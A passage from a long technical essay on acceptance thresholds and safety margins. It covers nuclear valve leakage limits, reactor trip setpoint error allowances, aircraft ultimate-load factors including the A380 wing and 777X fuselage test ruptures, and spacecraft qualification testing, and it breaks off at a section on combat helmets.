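Valves that narrowly failed the leakage test would contribute little of the gas that escaped in an accident. The NRC's figures imply an average leak of 390 scfh per valve, of which gross failures contribute 375 and the near misses about 9. Passing the near misses would have added almost no risk, but the gross failures, which account for nearly all of the existing risk, would have remained.

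A steam line leaks badly only if both of its valves do. If each valve has a 25% chance of a gross leak, and the two fail independently, the chance for one line is about 6%. For a reactor with four lines, the chance of at least one bad leak is about 25% by the end of an operating cycle. Crews repaired the valves before each restart, so the NRC took the chance at the start of the cycle as zero and used the average, 12.5%, as its estimate of the chance that a typical reactor would have a badly leaking steam line at the moment of an accident. Because failures were clustered, the chance was probably much higher at a few stations and lower elsewhere.

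The NRC had been tracking the leakage control systems since 1978 as *Generic Issue C-8*, one of its numbered safety questions common to many plants, and had given the issue low priority. In 1983 it widened the issue to include the leaking valves and raised the priority to high.

### Repairing the valves

NRC staff compared the possible remedies by their effect on *person-rem*, the total radiation dose across everyone exposed. They estimated the existing risk at 13,300 person-rem over the remaining life of 50 plants. Installing a leakage control system at every plant that lacked one, and using these systems only as a backup, would reduce this to 12,100 for $34 million. Fixing the valves would reduce it to 2,370 for $15 million. The staff warned that the risk figures could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, but the advantage of fixing the valves was large.

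The owners of boiling water reactors had already formed a committee to find out why the valves leaked. In February 1984 it recommended changes to maintenance, valve design and test methods. Most plants had been grinding or polishing the valves' sealing surfaces. At least one had also fitted thicker stems, altered the rails that guide the valve into place and increased the closing force.

The committee then collected 329 test results from 24 plants and sent them to the NRC in 1988.

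| Leak rate | 1979–1981 survey | Owners' 1988 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 11.5 scfh | 58% | 77% |
| 11.5 to 100 scfh | 17% | 12% |
| Above 100 scfh | 25% | 2% |
| Failed, no exact reading | not listed separately | 9% |

Only five tests had a measured leak above 100 scfh, and the largest was between 500 and 550. Another 29 had entries such as "greater than 42.3" or "high". Even if all 29 leaks were above 100 scfh, the share of gross failures would be about 10%, well below the earlier 25%. Jamison and colleagues assumed that the unmeasured leaks followed the same pattern as the measured ones above 30 scfh, which gave an average leak of about 30 scfh per valve, down from 390.

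The owners supplied the results, which did not cover every plant. Some of the valves were new, so the survey is not a before-and-after comparison of the same equipment. However, the committee included most of the plants with the worst records, and Jamison and colleagues thought the sample was more likely to understate the industry's performance than to overstate it.

The case for a higher limit was stronger by 1988 than in 1981, because better maintenance had removed most of the gross failures and left mainly near misses. Of the 45 failures with a measured leak, 40 were below 100 scfh. Raising the limit to 100 scfh would have brought the pass rate to at least 90%.

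Graves recommended closing Issue C-8 without new requirements, and the NRC did so in 1990. Adding control systems to the 21 plants without them would have cost at least $5,200 for each person-rem avoided, even on assumptions that favoured the systems. Graves wanted the NRC to keep watching the valves and said it should not allow a return to the leak rates seen before 1983.

### Whether repairs make valves worse

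A tight leakage limit could in principle cause some valves to exceed it. Grinding a valve's seat to stop a small leak removes metal, and a poor repair might leave the valve sealing less well at the next outage. If this happened often, raising the limit would improve the valves by avoiding unnecessary repairs.

The owners' survey allows a rough check because it lists the next test result for some repaired valves, including 15 repairs to valves made by Atwood & Morrill. Four of these repairs were on valves that had leaked less than 20 scfh, and all four valves passed their next test. The other 11 were on valves that had leaked more than 40 scfh or had no exact reading, and eight of those failed again.

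The repeat failures came from valves that had leaked heavily to begin with, whereas if repairs were ruining sound valves, some small leaks should have become large ones. One valve had a reading of "high" at three tests in a row, although the crew brought it within the limit each time, which looks more like a fault that the repairs did not cure than damage they caused. A Rockwell valve is harder to interpret because it leaked 108 scfh in 1985, nothing after repair, and 530 scfh two years later. With so few cases, the survey cannot rule out damage from repairs, but it gives little support to the idea that fixing near misses does harm.

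Each of the four repairs to valves with small leaks took between 82 and 156 hours of work and exposed the workers to a combined dose of 0.3 to 0.6 rem.

### Raising the limit

Jamison and colleagues acknowledged that 11.5 scfh might be needlessly strict for such large valves, but they gave four reasons against a large general increase:

- A plant would still have to show that doses outside the site stayed within the guidelines after an accident.
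- The dose to operators in the control room might be the tighter constraint, and improving the control room could cost more than the plant saved on valve repairs.
- The good results of the 1980s came from crews working to meet 11.5 scfh, and nobody knew how well the valves would perform if crews worked to a looser limit.
- Most valves now passed, so the existing limit was achievable.

The last reason is weaker than it sounds, because a reactor has eight of these valves. If each passes 77% of the time, independently of the others, all eight pass in only about 12% of outages. The concern about maintenance is harder to dismiss. With a limit of 100 scfh, a valve that normally leaks 5 scfh could leak almost 20 times as much and still pass.

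At least one owner had already asked to raise its plant's limit, in April 1988, from 25 to 100 scfh for all main steam lines together, and the NRC refused (NRC, 2020). The NRC's catalogue entry does not name the plant or give a reason.

Seven years later, the NRC approved a larger increase at Limerick, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania. The old dose analysis assumed a leak of 11.5 scfh. The new limits were 100 scfh for any one valve and 200 scfh for all four steam lines combined, according to the Federal Register's *Philadelphia Electric Company (Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2); Exemption* (1995). The limit for one valve rose almost ninefold, but the combined limit kept the increase in the total permitted leak to about fourfold, from 46 to 200 scfh.

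Limerick's owner supported the change with a new dose analysis, using a method from the owners' group. The change removed the leakage control system and relied on the steam lines and condenser to hold the leaked gas. The analysis added the new doses to the old ones, which already included some valve leakage, so the total was somewhat high. It was still within the limits for the public and the control room.

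Graves's estimates of the population dose depend heavily on the escape route. He estimated that a leak of 46 scfh through the control system would give 110 person-rem per accident, while a leak of 400 scfh held in the condenser would give only 56. But if an earthquake broke the steam lines and the gas escaped directly, the same 400 scfh leak would give 104,000 person-rem.

Limerick's higher limit therefore depends on equipment that NRC staff had decided not to rely on in the 1970s. By 1990 there was better evidence that this equipment would hold up. Jamison and colleagues cite records of past earthquakes in which steam lines, valves and condensers often survived shaking far stronger than they were designed for. The dose guidelines had not changed, but relying on the condenser allowed a much higher leak rate.

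Each US plant has its own leakage limit for these valves, given in its technical specifications. An owner who wants a higher limit has to support it with a dose analysis for that plant. In 1990 the typical limit was still 11.5 scfh per valve.

### The 0.75 rule before restart

Gas can also escape through other valves, seals around cables and pipes, and the containment walls. Engineers measure the total leakage by pressurising the whole building, then compare it with the amount that the accident analysis allows (L<sub>a</sub>).

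Under the standard technical specifications, a plant may restart after this test only if the measured leakage is below 0.75 L<sub>a</sub>. During operation the limit is L<sub>a</sub>. The difference allows for deterioration before the next test. If a plant's allowed leakage is 1% a day and it measures 0.8%, it must find and fix leaks before restarting, even though 0.8% is acceptable as a measure of how the building has performed since its last test.

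The relief valves originally had no such gap between their as-left and as-found limits. The rate of deterioration this gap allows depends on the time between tests. Plants once tested the whole containment three times in ten years. In 1995 the NRC let those with good records test once in ten years, and a draft of the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Industry Guideline for Implementing Performance-Based Option of 10 CFR Part 50* (2005) proposed once in 15 years. A gap of a quarter of L<sub>a</sub> allows leakage to grow by 7.5% of L<sub>a</sub> a year when tests are 40 months apart, but only 1.7% a year when tests are 15 years apart.

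The institute, which represents the nuclear industry, argued that the longer interval was safe because few whole-building tests had failed, and only by small amounts. It also cited studies showing that the risk to the public hardly changes with leakage at these levels. A plant that failed a test would have to pass one before restarting and another within 48 months before it could return to the long interval.

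## Reactor trip settings and margins calculated from error

The 1% tolerance on relief valves began as a manufacturing standard, but US plants calculate the margins for their automatic shutdown instruments. Engineers estimate how far off each instrument could be, combine the estimates, and keep the distance between the setting and the point where the reactor needs protection at least as large as the combined error.

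An *instrument channel* consists of a sensor, such as a pressure gauge, and the electronics that act on its signal. When the signal reaches the channel's setpoint, the channel *trips*, which shuts down the reactor or starts an emergency system.

Plants once reported so many drifting setpoints that the NRC took up the problem as a generic safety issue, according to the NRC's *Issue 3 Set Point Drift Instrumentation*. The Instrument Society of America (ISA, now the International Society of Automation) drafted a standard in 1979, and the NRC endorsed it in 1986. But in late 1988, inspectors at the Oyster Creek plant found that the owner had chosen margins arbitrarily and had not thoroughly accounted for possible errors, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 89-68* (1989).

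The guidance in force is Regulatory Guide 1.105, the NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), which endorses the 2018 edition of the standard ISA-67.04.01. The NRC's longer 2014 draft of the same title explains more of the reasoning but never took effect. According to the NRC's *DG-1363 Nonconcurrence Support Documents*, the draft drew more than 600 comments, and the agency dropped it because a revised ISA standard was coming.

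### From the safety limit to the setting

A hypothetical channel trips the reactor when pressure gets too high. Its settings depend on a chain of values, each a little lower than the one before.

| Value | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | 1,050 psi | Limit that protects the barriers against a release of radioactive material |
| Analytical limit | 1,000 psi | Pressure at which the safety analysis assumes that protective action starts |
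| Allowable value | 991.7 psi | Highest acceptable as-found value |
| Limiting setpoint | 991 psi | Highest acceptable as-left value |
| Nominal setpoint | 985 psi | Value that technicians aim for |

The analytical limit is below the safety limit because pressure can keep rising while the equipment responds. Safety analysts calculate this gap. The instrument calculation starts from the analytical limit and works down.

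The margin has to allow for the differences between calibration and accident conditions. Technicians measure the setpoint under test conditions, with test equipment that has its own error. In an accident months later, the instrument may have drifted, and the air around it may be much hotter. The pressure at which the channel would trip is therefore uncertain even when the measured setpoint is known.

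### Combining the errors

Suppose the channel has three random errors: 6 psi from accident conditions around the instrument, 3 psi from drift between calibrations, and 2 psi from the calibration itself. If the errors are independent, they are unlikely all to reach their extremes in the same direction at once. Engineers therefore combine them by the square root of the sum of the squares, as with the fan and its meter:

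√(6² + 3² + 2²) = 7 psi

Simple addition would give 11.

The channel also has a *bias* of 2 psi, an error that always makes it trip late. Engineers add the bias in full because it can't cancel out. The total allowance is 7 + 2 = 9 psi, and the limiting setpoint is 1,000 − 9 = 991 psi. A bias in the safe direction could offset an unsafe one, but NRC staff ask owners to say whether they have done this and to justify the choice.

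Each random error in the example is a 95% figure, meaning that 95% of errors of that kind are no larger in either direction. On a normal curve this is 1.96 standard deviations. The combined 7 psi is also a 95% figure, so 5% of combined errors are larger. Half of those would make the channel trip early, so a channel left at 991 psi has about a 2.5% chance of tripping above the analytical limit because of instrument error. This doesn't include the chance that the channel is broken.

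The 2018 standard requires 95% confidence that each random estimate covers 95% of all errors, not just those in the sample. This rule is known as 95/95. A small sample may show less variation than the instruments really have, so engineers multiply its standard deviation by more than 1.96. For normally distributed errors, standard statistical tables give a multiplier of about 2.2 for 100 readings and 3.4 for ten. Earlier editions explained how to combine errors but gave no criterion for how large each random estimate had to be.

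A large allowance can push the setpoint down towards normal operating pressure and cause needless shutdowns. In the 2014 draft, NRC staff strongly discouraged owners from reducing the margin between the limiting setpoint and the analytical limit to avoid this. They instead suggested better instruments, more accurate test equipment or more frequent calibration, all of which reduce the error.

### Room below the allowable value

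The allowable value is the acceptance threshold for the as-found test, and methods of calculating it differ. GE-Hitachi's *GEH Methodology for Implementing TSTF-493 Revision 4* (2011) includes every error except drift in the margin between the analytical limit and the allowable value, because the as-found reading already includes any drift that has occurred. In the example, that margin is √(6² + 2²) + 2, or 8.3 psi, which puts the allowable value at 991.7.

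This is only 0.7 psi above the limiting setpoint. Between calibrations, drift and calibration error normally move the reading by up to √(3² + 2²) = 3.6 psi either way. Leaving the channel at exactly 991 would protect the reactor, but more than a third of properly working channels would exceed the allowable value and fail the next test.

GE-Hitachi addresses this by adding a second margin, between the allowable value and the final setpoint, to cover the errors present during calibration. The company calls it the "LER Avoidance Margin", after the licensee event reports it is meant to prevent. With a margin of 3.6 psi, the setpoint would be about 988, and about 2.5% of properly working channels would exceed the allowable value when tested. The example plant chose a lower setpoint, 985, which reduces this to roughly one test in 7,000.

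The extra room also makes the allowable value a poor detector of faults. Suppose a channel is left at 985 psi and found at 990 psi at the next test. A sound channel drifts that far in fewer than one test in 100, but the older technical specifications required no action because 990 psi is still below the allowable value.

### Separate limits for finding and leaving

In September 2002, while reviewing one plant's request for a licence amendment, the NRC raised a concern that some methods of calculating allowable values might not be conservative enough. The discussion that followed also covered how plants used these values, which many owners treated as the legal safety setting. NRC staff argued that the limiting setpoint, not the allowable value, protected the safety limit, and that a reading on the safe side of the allowable value did not prove that a channel was working properly.

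The NRC set out this position in August 2006 in a regulatory issue summary, RIS 2006-17. The agency expected owners to check how far each setpoint had moved since the last test and compare the change with a two-sided band. The Nuclear Energy Institute had asked the agency to hold back the summary. The NRC (2006) replied that the matter raised no safety concern requiring immediate action and that the summary did not oblige owners to do anything specific.

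The industry responded with TSTF-493, a proposal from the same task force that later drafted the relief-valve changes. In an early revision, the task force said that the industry did not share the NRC's concern and called the proposal a compromise. In May 2010, the NRC made Revision 4 available for plants to adopt. TSTF-493 excludes mechanical relief valves because the ASME test programme already tracks them.

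TSTF-493 gives each channel two tolerances around its chosen setpoint:

- The *as-left tolerance* covers the accuracy of the instrument and the test equipment and how finely a technician can read the result. In the example these make up the 2 psi calibration error, so technicians must leave the channel between 983 and 987 psi.
- The *as-found tolerance* adds expected drift, which makes it 3.6 psi. Technicians should find the channel between 981.4 and 988.6 psi.

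The 6 psi error from accident conditions is in neither tolerance, because those conditions are absent during a test.

If the plant used the as-left tolerance for both purposes, as the relief-valve rules once did, it would fail many sound channels. The table shows how different bands affect a sound channel and one whose fault has shifted its setpoint by 5 psi, assuming normally distributed errors.

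| As-found band | Sound channels outside it | Faulty channels outside it |
|---|---|---|
| ±2 psi | 28% | 95% |
| ±3.6 psi | 5% | 78% |
| ±7 psi | 0.01% | 14% |

The ±7 band uses the channel's whole random error, including the part that appears only in an accident. It would almost never flag a sound channel, but it would miss six out of seven faulty ones. NRC staff considered the 5% false alarm rate an appropriate balance. They also wanted the lower limit enforced. A channel whose setpoint has fallen would trip early, but an unexpected fall may also be a sign of a failing instrument.

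A single estimate of drift therefore can't be conservative in both calculations. Overestimating errors is safer when engineers choose the setpoint, because it adds margin below the analytical limit, but a low estimate is safer for the as-found band, because a smaller band catches more faults.

A loose as-left tolerance can also hide faults. NRC staff suspected that some plants had set theirs much wider than technicians needed. TSTF acknowledged the risk but pointed out that technicians then adjust the channel less often, which makes its long-term drift easier to see in the record. They can see that drift properly only if they compare each as-found reading with the previous as-left reading. If they leave a channel at 987 psi and later find it at 989, it has moved only 2 psi, but measured from the nominal setpoint of 985 it is 4 psi high and outside the band.

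### When a reading prompts an investigation

Under TSTF-493, a test has four possible results instead of two.

| As-found reading in the example | What staff do |
|---|---|
| 983 to 987 psi | Record it |
| Outside that range, but within 981.4 to 988.6 psi | Reset the channel to within the as-left tolerance |
| Below 981.4 psi, or above 988.6 and up to 991.7 psi | Reset the channel and evaluate it before returning it to service |
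| Above 991.7 psi | Declare the channel inoperable until they have reset and evaluated it |

A reading of 990 psi is in the third row. The channel would still have tripped in time, so it counts as operable but degraded. The technician resets it and checks how it responds. Staff may also review how quickly the setpoint moved and the channel's previous results. If they conclude that the channel is working as required and should pass its next test, they return it to service. They also enter the result in the plant's corrective action programme, where engineers review the decision and watch for a trend. If staff can't establish that the channel is working properly, they must declare it inoperable, even though the reading never crossed the allowable value.

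The evaluation has to allow for chance, because a plant that tests 100 sound channels should expect about five to fall outside their as-found bands. In the 2014 draft, NRC staff would have let an owner accept such a result if it was neither "acute" (so large that it is statistically unlikely) nor "chronic" (more frequent than expected). If results are independent, a sound channel has only a one in 400 chance of being outside its band in two given consecutive tests, so a repeat is much stronger evidence of a fault than a single result. A repeat could also mean that the instrument is fine but the engineers' estimate of its drift is wrong, in which case the calculation needs correcting.

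This procedure handles near misses more sensibly than the old relief-valve rule did. It also relies more on judgement, because a technician and an engineer have to decide what "working as required" means for a particular channel.

### Where the calculation can fail

The square-root formula is valid only for independent errors. Suppose high temperature causes both the 6 psi error and the 3 psi error, so they rise together. They add to 9 psi, the combined random error is √(9² + 2²) = 9.2, and the limiting setpoint should be 988.8 instead of 991. A channel left at 991 would have about a 7% chance of tripping above the analytical limit, nearly three times the intended chance.

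Drift over a long interval also raises the question of whether errors are independent. In an example from the NRC's 2021 guide, a manufacturer quotes drift of 0.25% of the instrument's range per six months, and the instrument runs for 24 months between calibrations. The drift over the four periods is 0.5% by root-sum-square if each period is independent of the last, or 1% by simple addition if the instrument keeps drifting the same way. In 2014 NRC staff wanted owners to use simple addition. The 2021 guide describes the long-running disagreement but does not prescribe either method. Simple addition is the cautious choice for the setpoint, but it widens the as-found band, which could hide a fault. If a plant has enough calibration records of its own, they are the best way to choose between the methods.

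The 95/95 rule requires a larger margin when there are few records. If the example's 3 psi of drift came from only ten readings, the larger multiplier would raise it to about 5.2 psi and lower the limiting setpoint to 989.8. Manufacturers often don't say whether their figures meet the 95/95 rule. When the data are too limited for a statistical estimate, the standard has engineers choose a value they can justify as an upper bound, document their reasons, and treat it as a 95/95 figure. The final margin then looks entirely statistical, although part of it is a judgement.

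Data on how instruments behave in accidents and earthquakes are usually scarce, and the accident error is the largest of the three in the example. If that error were 8 psi instead of 6, the correct limiting setpoint would be 989.2. Years of routine calibration would not reveal the mistake, because technicians test the channel under ordinary conditions.

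## Aircraft wings, spacecraft and fixed test factors

Reactor engineers calculate the margin for a trip setting from the errors of that particular channel, whereas airliner designers use a fixed factor. The designers estimate the greatest load they expect the structure to meet in service, multiply it by 1.5, and show that the structure can carry the result. The factor is the same for every airliner, however accurate the load estimates are.

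### Limit load and ultimate load

The *limit load* is the greatest load expected in service, for example in extreme turbulence or a hard landing. The *ultimate load* is 1.5 times as large, a factor set by 14 CFR 25.303 (*Factor of safety*), a US regulation last amended in 1970. The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *Proof of Structure* (2014) restates that the structure must carry limit load without harmful permanent deformation and ultimate load without failure. A wing that stays slightly bent after a test to 1.4 times limit load can still comply if it also carries 1.5 times limit load without breaking.

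In a full-scale test, ultimate load is the acceptance threshold. Manufacturers worry about the margin between that threshold and the load at which the structure breaks.

Under 14 CFR 25.307, *Proof of structure*, a manufacturer may rely on calculation alone for kinds of structure where experience has shown that the calculations are reliable. Otherwise it must test to loads "sufficient to verify structural behavior" up to ultimate load. Under the earlier wording, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the FAA could require ultimate load tests where tests to limit load might be inadequate. When the FAA proposed the change in *Harmonization of Airworthiness Standards*, it explained that a sufficient test might in some cases stop short of ultimate load.

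Most of the evidence comes from calculation, because engineers cannot test every loading condition. They still normally test a new design to ultimate load. These tests often permanently deform the structure, so engineers have to choose which few conditions to apply to the specimens they have.

A single specimen might also be stronger than the average aircraft off the production line. The FAA's guidance corrects for this only when a manufacturer relies on tests alone and the part has no second load path to take over if it breaks. The manufacturer must then raise the test load to allow for variation in the material. For metal parts, it may use an extra factor of 1.15, which puts the threshold at 1.725 times limit load. Parts with several load paths need no such correction.

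### Where 1.5 came from

In September 1900 Wilbur Wright told his father he was building his machine to carry about five times his weight. By the 1920s, American engineers generally believed their aircraft had a factor of safety of about 2, meaning that flight would impose no more than half the load the structure was designed for. *Factor of Safety* (Muller and Schmid, 1978), a history written for the US Air Force, describes how flight tests undermined this belief. In 1924 James Doolittle pulled a fighter up sharply and recorded 7.8 g (a load 7.8 times the aircraft's weight). The design figure was 8.5 g, so the actual factor in that manoeuvre was 1.09. The Army raised the design figure for fighters to 12 g, and by 1930 a fighter had reached 9 g in tests, a factor of 1.33.

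The 1930 tests also measured tail loads of about two-thirds of the design loads. One group of engineers assumed that the factor should be 2 and concluded that the design loads were too low. Another group thought the same measurements supported a factor of 1.5. Muller and Schmid call the second interpretation statistically weak, but it matched practice, since aircraft regularly flew at two-thirds of their design load and came back undamaged.

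The Army Air Corps applied a safety factor of 1.5 to tail loads in 1930 and to the whole aircraft in March 1934. A. Epstein, who wrote the Air Corps' structural specification, later said the factor began as "an opinion" about what service flying was like. In Britain the matter was still unsettled ten years later, when Montagnon (1944) argued for the lower factor in *The case for factors of safety of 1.5 instead of 2.0*.

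Another explanation is that 1.5 was the ratio of breaking strength to yield strength (the stress at which metal deforms permanently) in the aluminium of the day. Muller and Schmid reject this because the alloy then in use had a ratio of about 1.7, and the one with a ratio near 1.5 was only just being introduced.

### What the factor is supposed to cover

NASA structural engineers Zipay, Modlin and Larsen describe a fairly narrow purpose for the factor in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*. It covers loads above the limit load, the extra bending those loads cause, and parts that are within their drawing tolerance but thinner than the stress analysis assumed. They say it does not cover mistakes in the analysis, poor design, variation in material strength or manufacturing errors such as misdrilled holes. Other controls are supposed to deal with those.

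Engineers in the 1930s wanted the 1.5 factor to cover a wider range of risks. The group that favoured 1.5 in 1930 wanted the extra 50% partly to allow for imperfect materials and approximate analysis. In 1939, the head of a military structures branch considered reducing the factor but decided against it after an explanation that mentioned fatigue, inaccurate stress analysis and shell fire.

The disagreement matters because a designer who uses part of the 50% to cover known weaknesses in the calculations leaves less for a storm that nobody predicted. Zipay and colleagues list the example of a BOAC Boeing 707 that broke up near Gotemba, Japan, in 1966 after meeting a gust considerably beyond its design limit. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 survived a dive in which the people on board felt up to 5 g.

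### The price of extra strength

A manufacturer could make a failed test very unlikely by building everything much stronger than 1.5 times limit load, but every aircraft would then carry the extra weight on every flight. Zipay and colleagues give a rule of thumb, derived from aluminium aircraft built between 1930 and 1950, in which structural weight is proportional to the factor of safety raised to the power 0.604. By this rule, designing for 1.4 instead of 1.5 would reduce structural weight by about 4%, and designing for 1.6 would add about 4%.

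If engineers can predict the breaking load of a new wing with a standard deviation of 3%, the method used for the fan gives the chance that the wing will fail the test.

| Predicted breaking load | Chance of failing at ultimate load | Added structural weight |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly ultimate load | 50% | None |
| 3% above | 16% | 1.8% |
| 6% above | 2.3% | 3.6% |

The risk is higher for a whole airframe, which breaks wherever it is weakest relative to the load. If ten independent areas each have a 2.3% chance of failing, the airframe would fail the test about one time in five, like the set of ten fans. A manufacturer that trims weight everywhere can therefore expect to narrowly fail a test occasionally, probably in one small area.

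### The A380 wing

Airbus was testing an A380 wing in Toulouse on 14 February 2006. Its engineers had already shown that the wing could carry limit load. It ruptured as they were raising the load from 1.45 to 1.5 times limit, according to ATW's *Other News* (2006). The tip was bent upward by 24.3 feet, according to AviationPros' *Airbus Sees No Delay to A380 Service* (2006). Both wings cracked at the same moment, between the engines.

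The breaking load of 1.45 was 3.3% below the required 1.5. Earlier weight-saving work might have left no room for error in the test, according to AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006). Airbus pointed out that its computer models had predicted the breaking load to within 3%. That is good accuracy for such a large structure, but the predicted strength was so close to the threshold that a 3% overestimate was enough to fail the test.

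The test showed that the weakness was in the stringers, the long stiffeners that support the wing's skin. Airbus decided to fit metal strips on top of them, which added 30 kg to each aircraft (16 kg of strips and 14 kg of bolts), according to a Flight International article copied in *A380 modification because of the test results*. By the NASA engineers' formula, strengthening the entire structure by the missing 3.4% would have added about two tonnes for every 100 tonnes of structure.

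The strips were a temporary measure for wings already built or being built. Kingsley-Jones reported in Flight International that wings from the eighteenth aircraft onward would be modified before reaching the final assembly line. In the longer term, Airbus planned to machine the extra strength into the parts.

The following month, Noël Forgeard, co-chief executive of Airbus's parent company EADS, told Flight International that the wing test "will not be redone" because the company had enough evidence that the wing was good. A contributor to an engineering mailing list wrote years later, in *QF 32 and the Airbus A380*, that Airbus never had to repeat it. Phil Hamblin, Airbus UK's head of A380 wing engineering, said the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had reviewed the test findings and "has approved our approach", although it had not yet approved the modifications. EASA and the FAA certified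 the aircraft on 12 December 2006, according to newstodate.aero's *Airbus A380 now certified by EASA and FAA* (2006). EASA's announcement describes the evacuation test but doesn't mention the wing, so the public account of EASA's reasoning about the wing comes mainly from Airbus.

Airbus modified the wing. EASA kept the threshold at 1.5 but accepted a different kind of evidence that the modified wing would pass. In the relief valve case, plants instead kept the same valves and asked for a wider tolerance.

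Accepting analysis was reasonable because the gap was so small. Engineers had measurements from the wing up to 1.45 and had to extend their calculations by only a few per cent to reach 1.5. Similarly, under the FAA's 2014 guidance, whether a failure below ultimate load requires another test depends on how well the manufacturer understands the failure and how far the test confirms the analysis. The argument would be much weaker for a wing that broke at 1.2, because the calculations would have to cover a far larger untested range.

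Even a near miss leaves some doubt, because the rupture ended the test before anyone could see whether another part of the wing would have broken at 1.47. The analysis was slightly wrong about the stringers, so it could also have been slightly wrong about that part.

### The 777X fuselage

Boeing came closer to the threshold in September 2019, when it bent the wings of a 777X test aircraft upward while forcing the front and rear of the fuselage down. The wingtips had risen more than 28 feet, compared with about 9 feet in normal flight. At 1.48 times limit load, the skin along the bottom of the fuselage, just behind the wing, buckled and tore open, according to a Seattle Times report republished as AviationPros' *Boeing 777X's Fuselage Split Dramatically During September Stress Test*. Aerospace Testing International's *Boeing confirms investigation into 777X load testing problems* gives Boeing's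 own figure, which is consistent with this, as about 99% of the final test load.

The rupture made the test aircraft a write-off. Air escaped from the pressurised cabin with a boom that shook the floor, the skin split part of the way up the side, and a passenger door fell out. The size of the hole depended on the energy stored in the structure and the compressed air, so it is a poor measure of how much stronger the fuselage needed to be. An FAA safety engineer, speaking anonymously, told the newspaper that a rupture so close to the target barely counted as a failure. The engineer expected Boeing to reinforce the weak area and prove by analysis that this covered the remaining 1%.

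The test had also been somewhat harsher than usual because Boeing had pressurised the cabin to about 10 pounds per square inch, which this kind of test does not normally require. The combined loads represented a manoeuvre at 3.75 g, which is 1.5 times the limit of 2.5 g. Normal flight reaches at most 1.3 g.

Two earlier Boeing tests put these results in proportion.

| Aircraft | Highest load, as a multiple of limit load | Share of ultimate load | Outcome |
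|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus A380 | 1.45 | 97% | Both wings cracked |
| Boeing 777X | 1.48 | 99% | Fuselage ruptured |
| Boeing 787 | 1.50 | 100% | Boeing stopped the test |
| Original Boeing 777 | 1.54 | 103% | Wings broke |

The original 777 passed in 1995 and the A380 failed, but their breaking loads differed by only about 6%. Although four well-known tests are not a representative sample of all airliners, they are consistent with manufacturers aiming just above the threshold. The 787 test provides less information about strength than the other three because Boeing did not break the wings. Boeing reports that they flexed upward by about 25 feet at 150% of the highest expected load. It then lowered them, probably because broken carbon composite can release harmful fibres, so the test showed only that the airframe could carry at least 1.5 times the highest expected load.

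### Testing a spacecraft design and testing each unit

Aircraft manufacturers load only a test specimen to 1.5 times limit load, then rely on production controls to keep later aircraft close to it. Spacecraft makers also test designs more severely than the units they deliver, but they test every delivered unit too. A *qualification test* uses a specimen that normally won't fly, and shows that the design has strength to spare. An *acceptance test* checks each flight unit for manufacturing faults such as bad solder joints and loose screws.

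NASA's GSFC-STD-7000 and the US Space Force's SMC-S-016 set temperature and vibration margins for these tests. The acceptance and qualification levels need to differ. For example, if engineers expect an electronics box to get no hotter than 40°C in orbit, they might test flight boxes for acceptance at 45°C and qualify the design at 50°C.

Suppose that defect-free boxes of this design stop working at 60°C on average, with a standard deviation of 4°C. About one in 11,000 would fail at the acceptance temperature of 45°C, and one in 160 at the qualification temperature of 50°C. If the maker tested 100 of these boxes at the acceptance temperature, the chance of at least one failure would be about 1%. At the qualification temperature it would be 46%, even though the boxes that failed would have worked in orbit.

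Vibration tests also wear out the hardware. Suppose the acceptance test shakes each box for one minute at the strongest vibration expected during launch, and the qualification test applies twice the vibration power (3 decibels more) for two minutes. Doubling the power raises the vibration's amplitude by about 41%. If fatigue damage grows with the fourth power of amplitude, each minute of qualification does as much damage as four minutes of acceptance, so a specimen that passes qualification has survived the equivalent of eight acceptance tests. A flight box can fail acceptance because of a loose screw, be repaired and retested, and still have most of its proven life left for the launch. Putting it through the qualification test would use up that life before launch.

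One qualification specimen is still weak evidence about the whole population. If the average box failed at 52°C instead of 60°C, a specimen would pass at 50°C about 69% of the time. About 4% of the flight boxes would then fail at 45°C, and the maker would reject ordinary units of a design it believed it had proven.

### Arbitrary factors and unlisted errors

Critics have objected to fixed factors almost since the factors were introduced. *Development of the rules governing the strength of airplanes*, an early history, already reports a desire to replace them with probability calculations. Sandauer (2017), in *A new look at the problem of safety factor in glider design*, objects to using a single factor to protect against both unexpectedly high loads and unexpectedly low strength, and proposes accounting for high loads by specifying an ultimate load directly.

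The same factor can also give very different levels of risk. Zipay and colleagues use a deliberately simple model in which loads are normally distributed around zero and every structure breaks at exactly its ultimate load. If limit load is three standard deviations from zero, a factor of 1.5 puts ultimate load at 4.5 standard deviations, and the chance that a load exceeds it is about 3 in a million. If limit load is only two standard deviations from zero, the same factor gives a chance of about 1 in 740, roughly 400 times higher.

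Factors are also reused outside the case they were set for. NASA commonly uses 1.4 for spacecraft. Zipay and colleagues trace this to a study of the booster for the X-20, a planned military spaceplane. The study paired the 1.4 with a factor of 1.1 against permanent deformation, but NASA programmes kept the 1.4 and generally dropped the 1.1. Similarly, a factor of 2.0 for certain untested parts turned into an informal rule that any part with a factor of 2.0 needed no test. NASA's later Constellation programme stated in its requirements that no factor by itself exempts a part from testing.

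The main reply is that a calculated margin covers only the errors that somebody thought to include, whereas a fixed factor provides some strength against the rest. On the first Space Shuttle flight, the pressure pulse from the booster ignition had a higher frequency than engineers expected and matched a natural bending frequency of the orbiter. One strut buckled, but the crew returned safely. Apollo 15 lost a parachute and hit the water at 10 metres per second instead of 8.5, with about 38% more energy. Engineers would have struggled to give either event a sensible probability beforehand. Muller and Schmid reviewed the Air Force's work on probability-based design and still expected that some factor would be needed, because it covers so many contingencies.

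This is a good argument for keeping a factor, but not for choosing 1.5 over 1.4 or 1.6, because nobody knows the size of errors that haven't been listed. Decades of flying with 1.5 are better evidence for it, but those aircraft also benefited from better forecasts, inspections and training, so their record doesn't show how much the factor contributed. When NASA accepted 1.4, it also updated the steering software on launch day to limit loads during the climb, restricted how spacecraft could fly during re-entry, and used flight measurements to check its structural models.

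## Combat helmets and a threshold far from actual performance

The A380 wing broke about 3% short of its acceptance threshold, while US Army helmets performed far better than their threshold required. Under a test that the Pentagon introduced in 2010, a new helmet design could pass even if bullets went through the shell in 17 of 240 shots. In test records from around that time, bullets went through in about one of every 1,700 shots.

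Hardly any good design would fail such a test. But helmets could also become many times easier to penetrate and still pass.

### The 20-shot test and the 240-shot test

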